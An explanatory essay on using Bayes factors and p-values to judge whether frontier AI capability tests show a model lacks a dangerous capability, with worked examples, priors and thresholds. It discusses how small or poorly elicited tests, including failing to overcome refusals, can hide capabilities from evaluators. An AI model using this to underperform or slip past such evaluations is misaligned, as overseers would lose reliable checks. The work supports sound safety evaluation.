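# Bayes factors as evidence that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability

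## What a non-significant capability test does and does not show

Companies that develop the most advanced AI models test them for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems without human direction. Often the model succeeds in few or none of its attempts, or people who use it show no statistically significant advantage over people who do not. Under the usual statistical standard, these results do not justify concluding that the model lacks the capability. A Bayes factor, a ratio that compares how well two hypotheses predicted the same data, might justify that conclusion.

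### Capability evaluations and thresholds

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, or can help a person do, when evaluators try to get the model's best performance. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes how companies use these tests. The companies work with experts in fields such as biology or computer security to identify how a severe harm could come about. They specify in advance which capabilities would make the risk intolerable without safeguards, then test for those capabilities. If a model crosses such a capability threshold, the developer may have to assess it further, add safeguards, or pause or restrict its development and release, according to a separate Frontier Model Forum report on thresholds (2025).

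Published thresholds are mostly descriptions in words. In its 2026 account of preparing the model Astra for release, OpenAI gives two ways for a model to reach its "Critical" level in cybersecurity, one of which is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention. For a statistical analysis, evaluators have to replace such a description with a number. A trial is one attempt at a test task, scored as success or failure. The success rate, *p*, is the long-run share of trials in which the model succeeds under a stated procedure. The threshold, *p*₀, is the lowest success rate at which the capability counts as dangerous.

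Developers sometimes report that a model falls below their threshold for a dangerous capability. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research. A month earlier it had judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. OpenAI, by contrast, announced in 2026 that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a new model. These judgments can draw on expert opinion and comparisons with earlier models as well as test scores, so no single statistical result settles them. But they rest partly on test scores, so it matters how strongly those scores can support a claim that a capability is absent.

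A low score also means little if the evaluators did the elicitation poorly. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and training that evaluators use to get a model's best performance in a test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework, which lists prompt engineering, fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and tool use, and gives overcoming the model's refusals as one purpose.

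### Counting successes and comparing people

Two designs are common in capability tests. In a counting design, evaluators give one model repeated trials, count its successes and compare the result with the threshold. In a comparison design, they randomly assign people to have access to the model or not, then compare how many in each group complete a task. The model's uplift is the improvement in people's performance when they have access to it.

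Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 comparison studies. All but one of the studies were randomised experiments with at least two groups. They ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Sample size greatly affects what a null result means, as the arithmetic below shows. One practitioner cautioned that a study has to pick a particular route to harm, and that finding no uplift on that route does not rule out uplift on others.

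Studies comparing novices with and without access to AI models have had mixed results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested novices in the laboratory and found no significant difference, with 5.2 per cent of those with models completing the core workflow and 6.6 per cent of those without.

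### P-values, errors and power

In a hypothetical test, evaluators randomly assign 40 novices to two groups of 20, one with the model and one without, and set everyone the same task. Five people succeed with the model and two succeed without it, a difference that is not statistically significant.

The null hypothesis is that the model makes no difference. If that is true, the same seven people would have succeeded in either group, and five of them were in the group with the model only by chance. About 20 per cent of the ways to divide the 40 people into two groups of 20 put five or more of the seven in that group. This figure is the p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis were true. (This is the one-sided form of Fisher's exact test, which counts only divisions that favour the model.) By convention, researchers call a result significant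 if the p-value is below 5 per cent, so this result is not significant, even though the success rate was two and a half times as high with the model. Six successes against one would have been significant, with a p-value of 4.6 per cent.

A test like this can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a significant result when the model makes no difference, and a false negative is a non-significant result when the model does help. The 5 per cent convention limits the chance of a false positive to one in twenty, but it does not limit false negatives. How often those occur depends on the size of the real effect and the number of participants. Researchers describe this using the test's power, which is the probability of a significant result when an effect of a stated size exists.

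If a model triples novices' chance of success, from 10 to 30 per cent, a study with 20 people in each group has a power of only about 34 per cent. Roughly two out of three such studies would therefore report no significant difference, and a developer could run one in good faith and be reassured by it.

The convention suits decisions where a false positive is the worse mistake, such as whether doctors should adopt a new drug, but in a test for dangerous capabilities a false negative is usually worse. Altman and Bland (1995) made a similar point about public health in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, a one-page note for medical readers. They thought it usually reasonable to reject a new treatment until positive evidence supports it, but questioned whether a lack of evidence could justify inaction about a possible hazard.

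### One p-value, two very different studies

Now suppose another team runs the same experiment with 2,000 people in each group and gets 217 successes with the model and 200 without.

| | Small study | Large study |
|---|---|---|
| People in each group | 20 | 2,000 |
| Successes with the model | 5 (25%) | 217 (10.85%) |
| Successes without the model | 2 (10%) | 200 (10%) |
| P-value | 0.20 | 0.20 |
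| 95% confidence interval for uplift, in percentage points | −9 to +38 | −1 to +3 |

The two p-values agree to two decimal places, but the confidence intervals, which give roughly the range of uplifts compatible with the data, differ greatly. The small study is compatible with a model that slightly lowers novices' chances of success and with one that more than quadruples them. In the large study, a model that tripled the success rate would have produced around 600 successes instead of 217, so the data almost rule out an effect of that size. A reader who sees only "p = 0.20, not significant" cannot tell which study the result came from.

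A design that counts successes has the same problem in a more extreme form. Suppose the evaluators test the null hypothesis that the success rate is no higher than the threshold, so that a significant result would indicate danger, and the model has zero successes in *n* trials. The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Here that means zero or more successes, which is certain, so the p-value is exactly 1 however many trials the evaluators ran.

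Real studies show much the same pattern as the invented ones. *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* (Hoekstra, Monden and colleagues, 2018) re-examined 43 null results from one year of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. On average, these results provided strong evidence that the treatment had no effect. But the strength of the evidence varied, and the p-value did not reliably predict it. Sample size was a better predictor, though still an imperfect one.

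### "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence"

Altman and Bland's "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" criticises doctors' habit of calling clinical studies without a significant result "negative", as if these had shown that the treatments did not differ. One study compared two treatments for internal bleeding in 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested that it needed 1,800. It had a 5 per cent chance of detecting the difference that the researchers considered worthwhile, yet they concluded that the treatments were equally effective. Of 24 studies of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack, only five reached significance, but the pooled data showed a 22 per cent reduction in deaths. According to Altman and Bland, the non-significant results long delayed recognition of the benefit of streptokinase, one of these drugs.

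A non-significant result on a capability test can be either absence of evidence or evidence of absence. It is absence of evidence when the data are about as probable if the model has the capability as if it lacks it. It is evidence of absence when the data are clearly more probable if the model lacks the capability.

Researchers sometimes treat a non-significant result as evidence that an effect is absent. *Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) examines a large project that repeated published experiments in cancer biology. For 15 effects that it treated as null results, the project counted a replication as successful if neither the original experiment nor the repeat was significant. By that rule, 11 of the 15 succeeded. Pawel and colleagues object that anyone can pass such a test by making the repeat small enough, and that the rule doesn't limit how often researchers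 falsely declare an effect absent.

Two of the 15 pairs show the contrast. All four experiments had non-significant results. In one pair, the original and the repeat both used very small samples and estimated a large effect with great uncertainty. In the other, the samples were larger and the estimates were close to zero. When Pawel and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, the data from the larger-sample pair were 5 and 4.1 times as probable under no effect as under the alternative they had specified. The ratios for the small-sample pair were close to one and slightly favoured an effect.

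Only one of the 15 pairs reached a Bayes factor of 3 in favour of absence in both the original and the repeat. The team also applied significance tests designed to show absence, using a generous definition of a negligible effect, and 4 pairs passed. Both counts depend on the analysts' choices, but no realistic choice brought the number back up to 11. Most of the apparent successes were inconclusive. Pawel and colleagues point out that a study typically needs a larger sample to detect the absence of an effect than its presence, which makes this result less surprising.

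The objection about small samples applies to AI developers. A company that treats "no significant uplift" as a pass can nearly always pass by recruiting few participants, whether or not it means to. The Frontier Model Forum advises caution about negative results, partly because a larger sample might reveal a capability that statistical noise had hidden.

### Whether a null result can count as positive evidence

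Some researchers doubt that tests can ever show that a model lacks a capability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that a success proves that the model can do at least that much, but a failure to find a capability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks it. The paper's main reason is that better elicitation, through prompting or tools, may turn failures into successes, and more trials with the same poor prompts would not help. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026) likewise concludes that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

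Other sciences face the statistical part of this problem too, and some of their researchers are more hopeful. *Using Bayes factor hypothesis testing in neuroscience to establish evidence of absence* (2020) argues that p-values can identify experimental manipulations that have an effect but not those that have none, and that Bayesian tests can do both. If that holds for AI models, a Bayes factor could turn a non-significant capability test into positive evidence that the capability is absent, and measure how strong that evidence is. The cancer biology reanalysis, which used two methods, gives some reason to doubt that Bayes factors are the only tool that can do this.

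Suppose evaluators give a model 20 trials at a task that stands in for a dangerous capability. They decide beforehand that a model with a success rate of 5 per cent or higher counts as dangerous. The model fails all 20 trials. The evaluators want to know how strongly this result supports the hypothesis that the model lacks the capability. They could state that hypothesis as a success rate of exactly zero or as a success rate below 5 per cent.

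## How a Bayes factor can favour absence

A clean result is zero successes in *n* trials, such as 20 failures in 20 trials. To calculate a Bayes factor from it, the evaluators need two hypotheses, each precise enough to give every possible result a probability. The absence hypothesis is that the model lacks the capability, and its simplest form is a success rate of exactly zero. The danger hypothesis is that the model has the capability. It is harder to state precisely, because a model with the capability might succeed in 1 per cent of trials or in 90 per cent.

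### Calculating the ratio

The calculation starts with the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data at a given success rate. If *n* independent trials each succeed with probability *p*, the probability that they all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a success rate of 5 per cent, 20 failures in a row have a probability of 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. At 20 per cent the probability is about 1 per cent, and at 50 per cent it is about one in a million.

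The danger hypothesis covers many success rates, so it has no single likelihood. Before seeing the data, the evaluators therefore choose a prior, which weights each success rate by how probable it would be if the model had the capability. The marginal likelihood is the average of the likelihoods, using these weights. If the danger hypothesis allowed only two success rates, 5 and 20 per cent, with equal weights, its marginal likelihood for the clean result would be the average of the two likelihoods, 18.5 per cent.

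A common default is the uniform prior, which gives the same weight to every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent. The average is then an integral:

∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 1)

For 20 trials this is 1/21, or 4.8 per cent. The same answer can be found without calculus by drawing 21 random numbers between 0 and 1. The first number is the model's success rate, and each of the other 20 stands for a trial, which succeeds if its number is lower than the first. All 20 trials fail only if the first number is the lowest of the 21, which has a 1 in 21 chance. The first number is equally likely to take any place in the order, so every count from 0 to 20 successes has the same probability. *A Review of Applications of the Bayes Factor in Psychological Research* (Heck, Boehm and colleagues, 2023) shows the same flat pattern in an example with 40 trials.

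The absence hypothesis needs no averaging. If the success rate is zero, every trial fails, so a clean result has a probability of 1. The Bayes factor for absence is the probability of the data under the absence hypothesis divided by their marginal likelihood under the danger hypothesis:

Bayes factor for absence = 1 ÷ 1/(*n* + 1) = *n* + 1

If a model fails all 20 trials, the Bayes factor in favour of absence is 21, meaning that this result is 21 times as probable if the model cannot do the task at all as it is under the danger hypothesis with a uniform prior on the success rate.

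### From prior odds to posterior odds

A Bayes factor of 21 does not mean that the odds are 21 to 1 that the model lacks the capability. Those odds also depend on how probable the two hypotheses were before the test. By Bayes's theorem, the probability of a hypothesis after the data is its earlier probability, times the probability of the data under that hypothesis, divided by the overall probability of the data. Dividing the formula for absence by the formula for danger cancels the overall probability and leaves:

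posterior odds of absence = Bayes factor for absence × prior odds of absence

Evaluators who start at even odds end at 21 to 1, a probability of about 95 per cent that the model lacks the capability. Others might start with only a 10 per cent probability of absence, perhaps because a similar model has already done the task. Their odds start at 1 to 9 and end at 21 to 9, a probability of 70 per cent.

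In *Improving Inferences about Null Effects with Bayes Factors and Equivalence Tests*, Lakens, McLatchie and colleagues suggest that psychologists can usually report the Bayes factor alone and let readers apply it to their own prior beliefs. Heck and colleagues show how much those beliefs can matter with an imaginary experiment on extrasensory perception, in which 26 of 40 people correctly guess which of two cards hides a picture. The Bayes factor is 2.8 in favour of a weak psychic ability, but a reader who gave that ability a 10 per cent chance beforehand should still give it only 24 per cent afterwards. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs posterior odds too, so it cannot leave the prior odds to its readers.

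### What one success does

If the model succeeds in even one of the 20 trials, the Bayes factor for absence drops to zero. The absence hypothesis assumes a success rate of exactly zero, so the data have probability zero under it, compared with 1/21 under the danger hypothesis. The Bayes factor would still be zero after one success and 10,000 failures.

Costa (2025), in *From Hume to Jaynes*, gets the same two numbers when discussing whether past sunrises can justify the belief that the sun will always rise. After *n* sunrises without an exception, the Bayes factor for "always" against a uniform prior is *n* + 1. After one exception, it is zero. Pierre-Simon Laplace had analysed the puzzle with a uniform prior alone. This keeps the probability of "always" at zero however many sunrises people see, because "always" is a single value in a continuous range and so has no prior probability. In the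 1930s Harold Jeffreys, who developed much of the theory of Bayes factors, gave "always" half of the prior probability.

A test of *p* = 0 relies on the same step. Data can make it probable that a model's success rate is exactly zero only if the evaluators gave that value some probability beforehand. Costa objects that this prior probability is arbitrary and that no data can settle it. The objection is sound, but it applies to the prior odds; the Bayes factor is 21 whether the prior probability is a half or a hundredth.

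The success also has to be genuine. A grading program might pass a wrong answer, or the task might have a shortcut that does not require the capability. Kaur (2026) allows for such mistakes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper on tests that try to provoke harmful outputs from models. If a procedure gives false positives with probability ε, Kaur counts a reproduced success as a factor of 1/ε in favour of the capability. When ε is 1 in 100, the factor is 100, which is strong evidence but not a refutation. Evaluators who rely on *p* = 0 therefore have good reason to inspect any apparent success by hand.

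### Why the ratio can point either way

When evaluators test whether the success rate exceeds the threshold, a clean result has a p-value of 1 however many trials they run. The Bayes factor for absence is 6 after five failures, 21 after 20 and 101 after 100. It grows because the calculation includes the danger hypothesis, under which longer runs of failures are less probable.

A p-value compares the data with the predictions of the null hypothesis alone. Dienes and Mclatchie (2017), in *Four reasons to prefer Bayesian analyses over significance testing*, argue that it therefore cannot distinguish good evidence for the null from hardly any evidence. Judging which of two hypotheses predicted the data better requires knowing how well each one did. Larger samples do not solve the problem, because when the null hypothesis is true, a p-value of 0.9 in a standard comparison of two averages is no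 more common with 10,000 participants than with ten.

If the Bayes factor for absence is well above 1, the data favour the model lacking the dangerous capability. If it is well below 1, they favour the model having it, and if it is close to 1, they favour neither.

A clean result raises the Bayes factor further above 1 when a model with the capability would have been more likely to succeed at least once. The uniform prior puts 95 per cent of its weight on success rates above 5 per cent, and most models with such rates would have succeeded at least once in 20 trials. If the danger hypothesis had specified a success rate of one in 1,000, the probability of 20 failures under it would have been 98 per cent. The Bayes factor would then have been 1.02, which is almost no evidence that the capability is absent.

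Kaur reports the same pattern for a set of 520 harmful requests, the size of a widely used test called AdvBench. A model that responds harmfully to 1 per cent of such requests would give no harmful responses to the whole set only 0.5 per cent of the time. For a model that responds harmfully to one request in 10,000, the figure is 95 per cent. Kaur adds that a test method's failure to draw harmful responses from a model is evidence of safety only if the method works less often on safe models than on unsafe ones.

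Dienes (2021) says in *Obtaining evidence for no effect* that researchers can get evidence that something does not exist only if they know how big it would be if it did.

Data can show no difference between groups and still favour neither hypothesis. Lakens and colleagues imagine a study in which two younger and two older people rate how trustworthy someone is, and both groups give the same average rating. The null hypothesis predicts no difference, but with only four people, this result would also be unsurprising if age had a moderate effect.

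Inconclusive results like this are common in some fields. *Using Bayes factors for testing hypotheses about intervention effectiveness in addictions research* re-examined 55 non-significant results from 12 studies. Eleven had a Bayes factor above 3 in favour of no effect, two had one above 3 in favour of an effect, and the other 42 fell in between. The null results from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that Hoekstra and colleagues re-examined were much more informative on average, so null results vary in how much evidence they provide for the absence of an effect.

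### The advocates' case

In *Using Bayes factor hypothesis testing in neuroscience to establish evidence of absence*, the neuroscientists Christian Keysers and Valeria Gazzola and the psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers recommend Bayes factors to researchers who want to show that a manipulation has no effect. They teach the method through worked examples in free software.

The psychologist Zoltan Dienes makes a similar case in *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results* (2014), which starts from the principle that evidence supports whichever theory predicted it most strongly. One of its examples concerns whether placebos and distraction relieve pain through the same mechanism. If they do, a placebo should help less when people are already distracted.

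In the experiment, a placebo reduced pain by about 0.4 units without distraction and 0.44 units with it. The difference was tiny and in the wrong direction for a shared mechanism (p = 0.746). This result alone could mean that the mechanisms are separate or that the experiment was too imprecise to tell.

To decide between these readings, Dienes worked out what a shared mechanism would predict. Distraction could remove anything from almost none of the placebo's benefit to all 0.4 units of it. Dienes treated every value in this range as equally plausible and averaged the likelihoods, as the evaluators did for success rates. The data were about 3.4 times as probable under separate mechanisms as under a shared one. Dienes considered this substantial evidence and concluded that the researchers did not need more data. It is still far from proof, because someone who began at even odds would be left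 with a 23 per cent probability that the mechanism is shared.

Another of Dienes's examples shows that a high p-value can be weak evidence that an effect is absent. Two imaginary experiments both find a difference of 1 unit, and the theory under test allows any difference from 0 to 20. In the first, the standard error, a measure of the estimate's imprecision, is 10, and the p-value is about 0.92. (Dienes prints 0.99, apparently by mistake.) The Bayes factor is only 1.6 in favour of no effect. In the second, the standard error is 1 and the p-value is 0.32, but the Bayes factor is nearly 6, which is much better evidence of no effect.

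High planned power does not guarantee that a finished study will provide strong evidence. Dienes and Mclatchie describe a replication of a study in which people judged a room to be darker after recalling something unethical they had done. The original difference was 13.3 watts of estimated lighting. The replication had 121 participants, enough for a planned power above 90 per cent, and found a difference of 5.5 watts with a p-value of 0.87. The Bayes factor was almost exactly 1. Dienes and Mclatchie point out that 5.5 watts is about halfway between no effect and the original effect. Noise seems to matter at least as much, since their figures imply a standard error of about 32 watts, more than twice the original effect.

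A Bayes factor can also favour absence when a study has low power. Another replication tested whether reminding Asian American women of their Asian identity improves their maths scores, and its power was only 24 per cent. Scores moved 4 percentage points in the wrong direction, and the Bayes factor was 3.2 in favour of no improvement. The power calculation came before the data, so it could not take this outcome into account.

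Dienes sees a further advantage of Bayes factors over power calculations and confidence intervals. To interpret a null result with those other methods, researchers have to specify the smallest effect that would matter, which is often the hardest part of a theory to specify. For a Bayes factor, a rough expected effect size or a maximum can be enough. The advantage is smaller in capability testing, because a developer that sets a threshold has already specified the smallest success rate that matters.

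### How large is large enough

Many researchers still use versions of the labels Jeffreys proposed for the strength of evidence. In a common version, a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 is weak or "anecdotal" evidence, 3 to 10 is moderate, 10 to 30 is strong, 30 to 100 is very strong and anything higher is extreme. The same labels apply to the reciprocals, so a factor between 1/10 and 1/3 is moderate evidence for the other hypothesis. On this scale the evaluators' factor of 21 is strong evidence.

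The labels are only a convention, and Heck and colleagues treat such verbal labels as subjective interpretations. Dienes and Mclatchie defend a Bayes factor of 3 as a minimum because, when an effect is about as large as expected, it often corresponds roughly to a p-value of 0.05, the standard psychologists already use. They note that other researchers prefer 6 or 10. In particle physics, the usual standard for a firm conclusion is closer to 50,000.

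For capability tests, the labels can greatly overstate the evidence. With a uniform prior, the Bayes factor is 3 after two failures and 10 after nine. Hardly anyone would call nine failed attempts strong evidence that a model cannot help to make a weapon. The factor is so high because the uniform prior puts half its weight on success rates above 50%, and nine failures count heavily against those rates. A different prior would give a different factor for the same nine failures.

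### How often the evidence misleads

Even a dangerous model will sometimes fail every trial by chance, which can produce a high Bayes factor for absence. If the danger hypothesis is true and fully specified, the probability of getting a factor of *k* or more is at most 1/*k*.

If evaluators gave 20 trials each to many dangerous models whose success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, as the uniform prior assumes, about one in 21 models would fail every trial and get a Bayes factor of 21. The rest would succeed at least once and get a factor of zero, so the average factor would be 1.

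For any pair of hypotheses, the average Bayes factor in favour of absence cannot be higher than 1 when the danger hypothesis is true. This average is calculated by multiplying each possible result's Bayes factor by the result's probability under the danger hypothesis, then adding up the products. In each product, the probability under the danger hypothesis cancels, leaving the probability under the absence hypothesis, and those probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. Because Bayes factors are never negative, Markov's inequality then implies that, if the danger hypothesis is true, the probability of a Bayes factor of 10 or higher is at most 1/10, and the probability of one of *k* or higher is at most 1/*k*.

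The bound has been known since the 1960s. As *A Bayes Factor Framework for Unified Parameter Estimation and Hypothesis Testing* (2024) describes, it still holds if researchers check the data continuously and stop as soon as the evidence looks strong enough. For example, evaluators who plan to stop at a factor of 10 will do so after nine straight failures. One in ten of the imaginary dangerous models fails nine times in a row, which is the most the bound allows. Repeatedly checking p-values offers no such protection, because each additional look is another opportunity for a significant result to occur by chance.

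However, Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *E-Values, Bayes Risk, Dual Role of Markov's Inequality*, point out that when the danger hypothesis has a prior spread over many rates, the bound holds on average over that prior but need not hold at each rate. For 20 trials and a uniform prior, the average hides very large differences between rates.

| Model's actual success rate | Chance of a Bayes factor of 21 for absence |
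|---|---|
| 1% | 82% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 20% | 1% |
| 50% | 0.0001% |
| Average over the uniform prior | 4.8% |

The evaluators in the example decided that a success rate of 5 per cent counts as dangerous. A model at that threshold would produce "strong" evidence of absence in more than a third of evaluations, although the bound seems to limit this to one in 21. The bound applies to the average across all models covered by the danger hypothesis, and that average is low because many of them are highly capable and would almost never fail all 20 trials. If the evaluators are mainly worried about models near the threshold, they could fix the danger hypothesis at 5 per cent, so that the bound applies to that rate. But the same 20 failures would then give a Bayes factor of only 2.8.

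## How the hypotheses and priors change the answer

The 20 failures gave a Bayes factor of 21 in favour of absence when the alternative hypothesis was a uniform prior on the success rate, but only 2.8 when it was a fixed success rate of 5 per cent. The whole difference comes from the assumption about how often a dangerous model would succeed.

The description of the danger hypothesis can change the strength of the evidence but not its direction. A clean result is certain if *p* = 0, and no hypothesis can give it a higher probability, so 20 failures favour *p* = 0 over every possible danger hypothesis. Depending on the description, the Bayes factor can be anything from barely above 1 to arbitrarily large. A report that a clean result "favours absence" is uninformative unless it gives the size of the factor and the prior used to calculate it.

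### What a dangerous model would look like

Statisticians often describe beliefs about a success rate with a beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), which weights each rate *p* in proportion to *p*ᵃ⁻¹(1 − *p*)ᵇ⁻¹. The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1). If *a* stays at 1 and *b* increases, the weight moves towards low success rates, and the average rate is 1/(1 + *b*). The marginal likelihood of a clean result is then

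∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)ⁿ × *b*(1 − *p*)ᵇ⁻¹ d*p* = *b*/(*n* + *b*)

and the Bayes factor for *p* = 0 is (*n* + *b*)/*b*, or 1 + *n*/*b*. One way to understand the formula is that Beta(1, *b*) is what a uniform prior turns into after *b* − 1 failures. The more failures the danger hypothesis already expects, the less another 20 count against it.

Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, derive the mirror image of this formula for universal laws, such as the conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In their version, a larger *b* means a false law would have fewer exceptions and so look more like a true one. They credit the biologist J. B. S. Haldane with the first calculation of a Bayes factor, in 1932.

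| Prior for a dangerous model | Average success rate | Weight on rates of 5% or more | Bayes factor for *p* = 0 after 20 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 95% | 21 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 50% | 86% | 8.0 |
| Beta(1, 9) | 10% | 63% | 3.2 |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 0.6% | 1.2 |

Under the uniform prior, a dangerous model's success rate is as likely to be above 50 per cent as below it. Under Beta(1, 9), its success rate averages 10 per cent and has only about a one in 500 chance of being above 50 per cent. A dangerous model is therefore more likely to fail all 20 trials under Beta(1, 9), which makes the 20 failures weak evidence that the model lacks the capability, whereas they are strong evidence under the uniform prior.

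Beta(1, 99) gives almost no evidence either way, but it is a poor danger hypothesis for evaluators whose threshold is 5 per cent, because more than 99 per cent of its weight is on models they would call safe. It would suit a much lower threshold, such as one success in 1,000 attempts, which might be appropriate if an attacker could easily try thousands of times and recognise a success.

*Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) uses the Jeffreys prior, which Harold Jeffreys recommended in 1946, as its main alternative to the uniform prior. *On Bayes factors for hypothesis tests* (Klauer, Meyer-Grant and Kellen, 2024) points out the prior's counterintuitive U shape. The prior puts 14 per cent of its weight on success rates below 5 per cent and another 14 per cent on rates above 95 per cent, as if a dangerous model would often fail nearly every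 time or succeed nearly every time. Under this prior, the probability of 20 failures is 12.5 per cent, which gives the factor of 8.

The uniform and Jeffreys priors have the same average success rate, yet one Bayes factor is more than two and a half times the other. When a model fails all 20 trials, the factor depends mainly on how much weight the prior puts close to zero, because models with very low success rates usually produce that result. The Jeffreys prior puts 6 per cent of its weight below a success rate of 1 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for the uniform prior.

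The choice of prior still matters with more data. After 1,000 failures, the uniform prior gives a Bayes factor of 1,001 and Beta(1, 99) gives 11. If the evaluators instead assumed the danger hypothesis and estimated the model's success rate, the two priors would give similar estimates of 0.10 and 0.09 per cent. Schad, Nicenboim and colleagues (2021) warn about this difference in *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors*. Strong data usually overwhelm the prior in an estimate, but the prior still affects a Bayes factor because the marginal likelihood averages the likelihood over the whole prior.

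None of these four priors comes from evidence about AI models. Evaluators could do better by giving the same task to models known to have the capability and basing the prior on those models' success rates. Where no such models exist, they could choose a cautious prior, as some software reliability researchers do.

### Zero, or only below the threshold

A developer usually needs to show only that a model's success rate is below the threshold at which the developer's policy applies, not that it is exactly zero. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 trials is far below the 5 per cent threshold. A rate of exactly zero is also hard to believe, because a language model normally picks each word partly at random and so has a tiny chance of producing almost any text.

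The Replication Index blog post *Bayes-Factors in Favor of the Nil-Hypothesis are Meaningless* makes a general version of this objection, arguing that no data can show that an effect is exactly zero, so researchers should instead name a range of effects too small to matter and test that. The objection has less force in a short test. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) observes that spreading the weight of a point hypothesis over a small interval makes no material difference to the kind of comparison it studies. With 20 trials, a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has a 99.8 per cent chance of recording no successes, so *p* = 0 is a good approximation of "close to zero". With 10,000 trials, that chance would be only 37 per cent, and the approximation would be poor.

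Evaluators can directly test the claim they care about, which is that the model's success rate *p* is below a threshold *p*₀. The absence hypothesis is then *p* < *p*₀, and the danger hypothesis is *p* ≥ *p*₀. In *Bayes factor approaches for testing interval null hypotheses*, Morey and Rouder (2011) developed methods of this kind for psychology. Each hypothesis covers a range of success rates, so each needs a prior over its range. The simplest choice is a uniform prior.

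Below the threshold, the average probability of a clean result is

(1/*p*₀) ∫₀^*p*₀ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = [1 − (1 − *p*₀)ⁿ⁺¹] / [*p*₀(*n* + 1)]

At or above the threshold, the range has a width of 1 − *p*₀, and the same integral from *p*₀ to 1 gives (1 − *p*₀)ⁿ/(*n* + 1). Dividing the first average by the second cancels *n* + 1:

Bayes factor for *p* < *p*₀ = [1 − (1 − *p*₀)ⁿ⁺¹] / [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)ⁿ]

If a model fails all 20 attempts at a task, and the threshold for having the capability is a 5 per cent success rate, the Bayes factor is about 37 in favour of the model lacking it. This assumes a uniform prior over the success rates on each side of the threshold. The average probability of 20 failures is then 63 per cent for rates below the threshold and 1.7 per cent for rates above it, and the Bayes factor is the ratio of the two.

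This version is less sensitive to an occasional success. One success in 20 trials would reduce the factor for *p* = 0 to zero, but the factor for *p* < 5% would fall only from 37 to 7.5. The smaller drop is reasonable because one success in 20 trials is not surprising for a model slightly below the threshold.

The factor of 37 looks like much stronger evidence than the 2.8, or 1/(1 − *p*₀)ⁿ, from comparing *p* = 0 with a rate of exactly 5 per cent. The increase comes from replacing the exact 5 per cent rate with a range from 5 to 100 per cent. A model at the threshold has a 36 per cent chance of failing all 20 trials, while models spread evenly over that range have an average chance of 1.7 per cent, which multiplies the factor by 21. Most of those models are far above the threshold, and their average success rate is 52.5 per cent. Replacing zero with the whole range below 5 per cent weakens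 the evidence, because it lowers the probability of failing all 20 trials from 100 to 63 per cent.

If the evaluators instead expect dangerous models to have success rates spread evenly between 5 and 10 per cent, the Bayes factor for *p* < 5% drops from 37 to 2.9. Twenty trials are also nearly useless for distinguishing success rates just below 5 per cent from those just above it. The clean result is only 1.2 times as probable at a success rate of 4 per cent as at 5 per cent.

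If the evaluators began with a uniform prior over all rates from 0 to 100 per cent, the factor of 37 raises the probability that the model is below the 5 per cent threshold to only 66 per cent. The prior odds of a rate below 5 per cent are 1 to 19, and multiplying them by 37 gives about 2 to 1.

A developer can report the factor of 2.8 as a minimum without defending any particular prior above the threshold. A model above the threshold is less likely to fail every trial than a model at it, so the factor in favour of *p* = 0 is at least 2.8 against any danger hypothesis that covers only rates of 5 per cent or more. Any higher figure depends on the assumption that dangerous models would succeed more often than the threshold requires.

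### Lindley's paradox

If the danger hypothesis covers many large effects, a Bayes factor can favour the absence of a capability even when a significance test finds an effect. Suppose researchers take 16,818 measurements and the average is 1.96 standard errors from zero. The p-value is 0.05, just low enough to reject the hypothesis of no effect, but Smithson (2019) calculates in *Can Bayes Factors "Prove" the Null Hypothesis?* that the same data give a Bayes factor of about 19 in favour of no effect.

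The figures come from a 1957 paper by Dennis Lindley. Statisticians call the conflict Lindley's paradox, or the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox because Jeffreys had described it in 1939. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (Robert, 2013) describes the general case, in which the sample grows while the average stays the same number of standard errors from zero. The p-value then does not change, but for almost any prior the Bayes factor in favour of no effect increases without limit.

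A standard error shrinks as the sample grows. With 16,818 measurements, 1.96 standard errors are only 0.015 standard deviations of the individual measurements. The alternative hypothesis in Smithson's calculation typically predicts effects of about one standard deviation, more than 60 times as large. An average of 0.015 fits an effect of zero rather badly, but it fits most of the effects the alternative predicts far worse.

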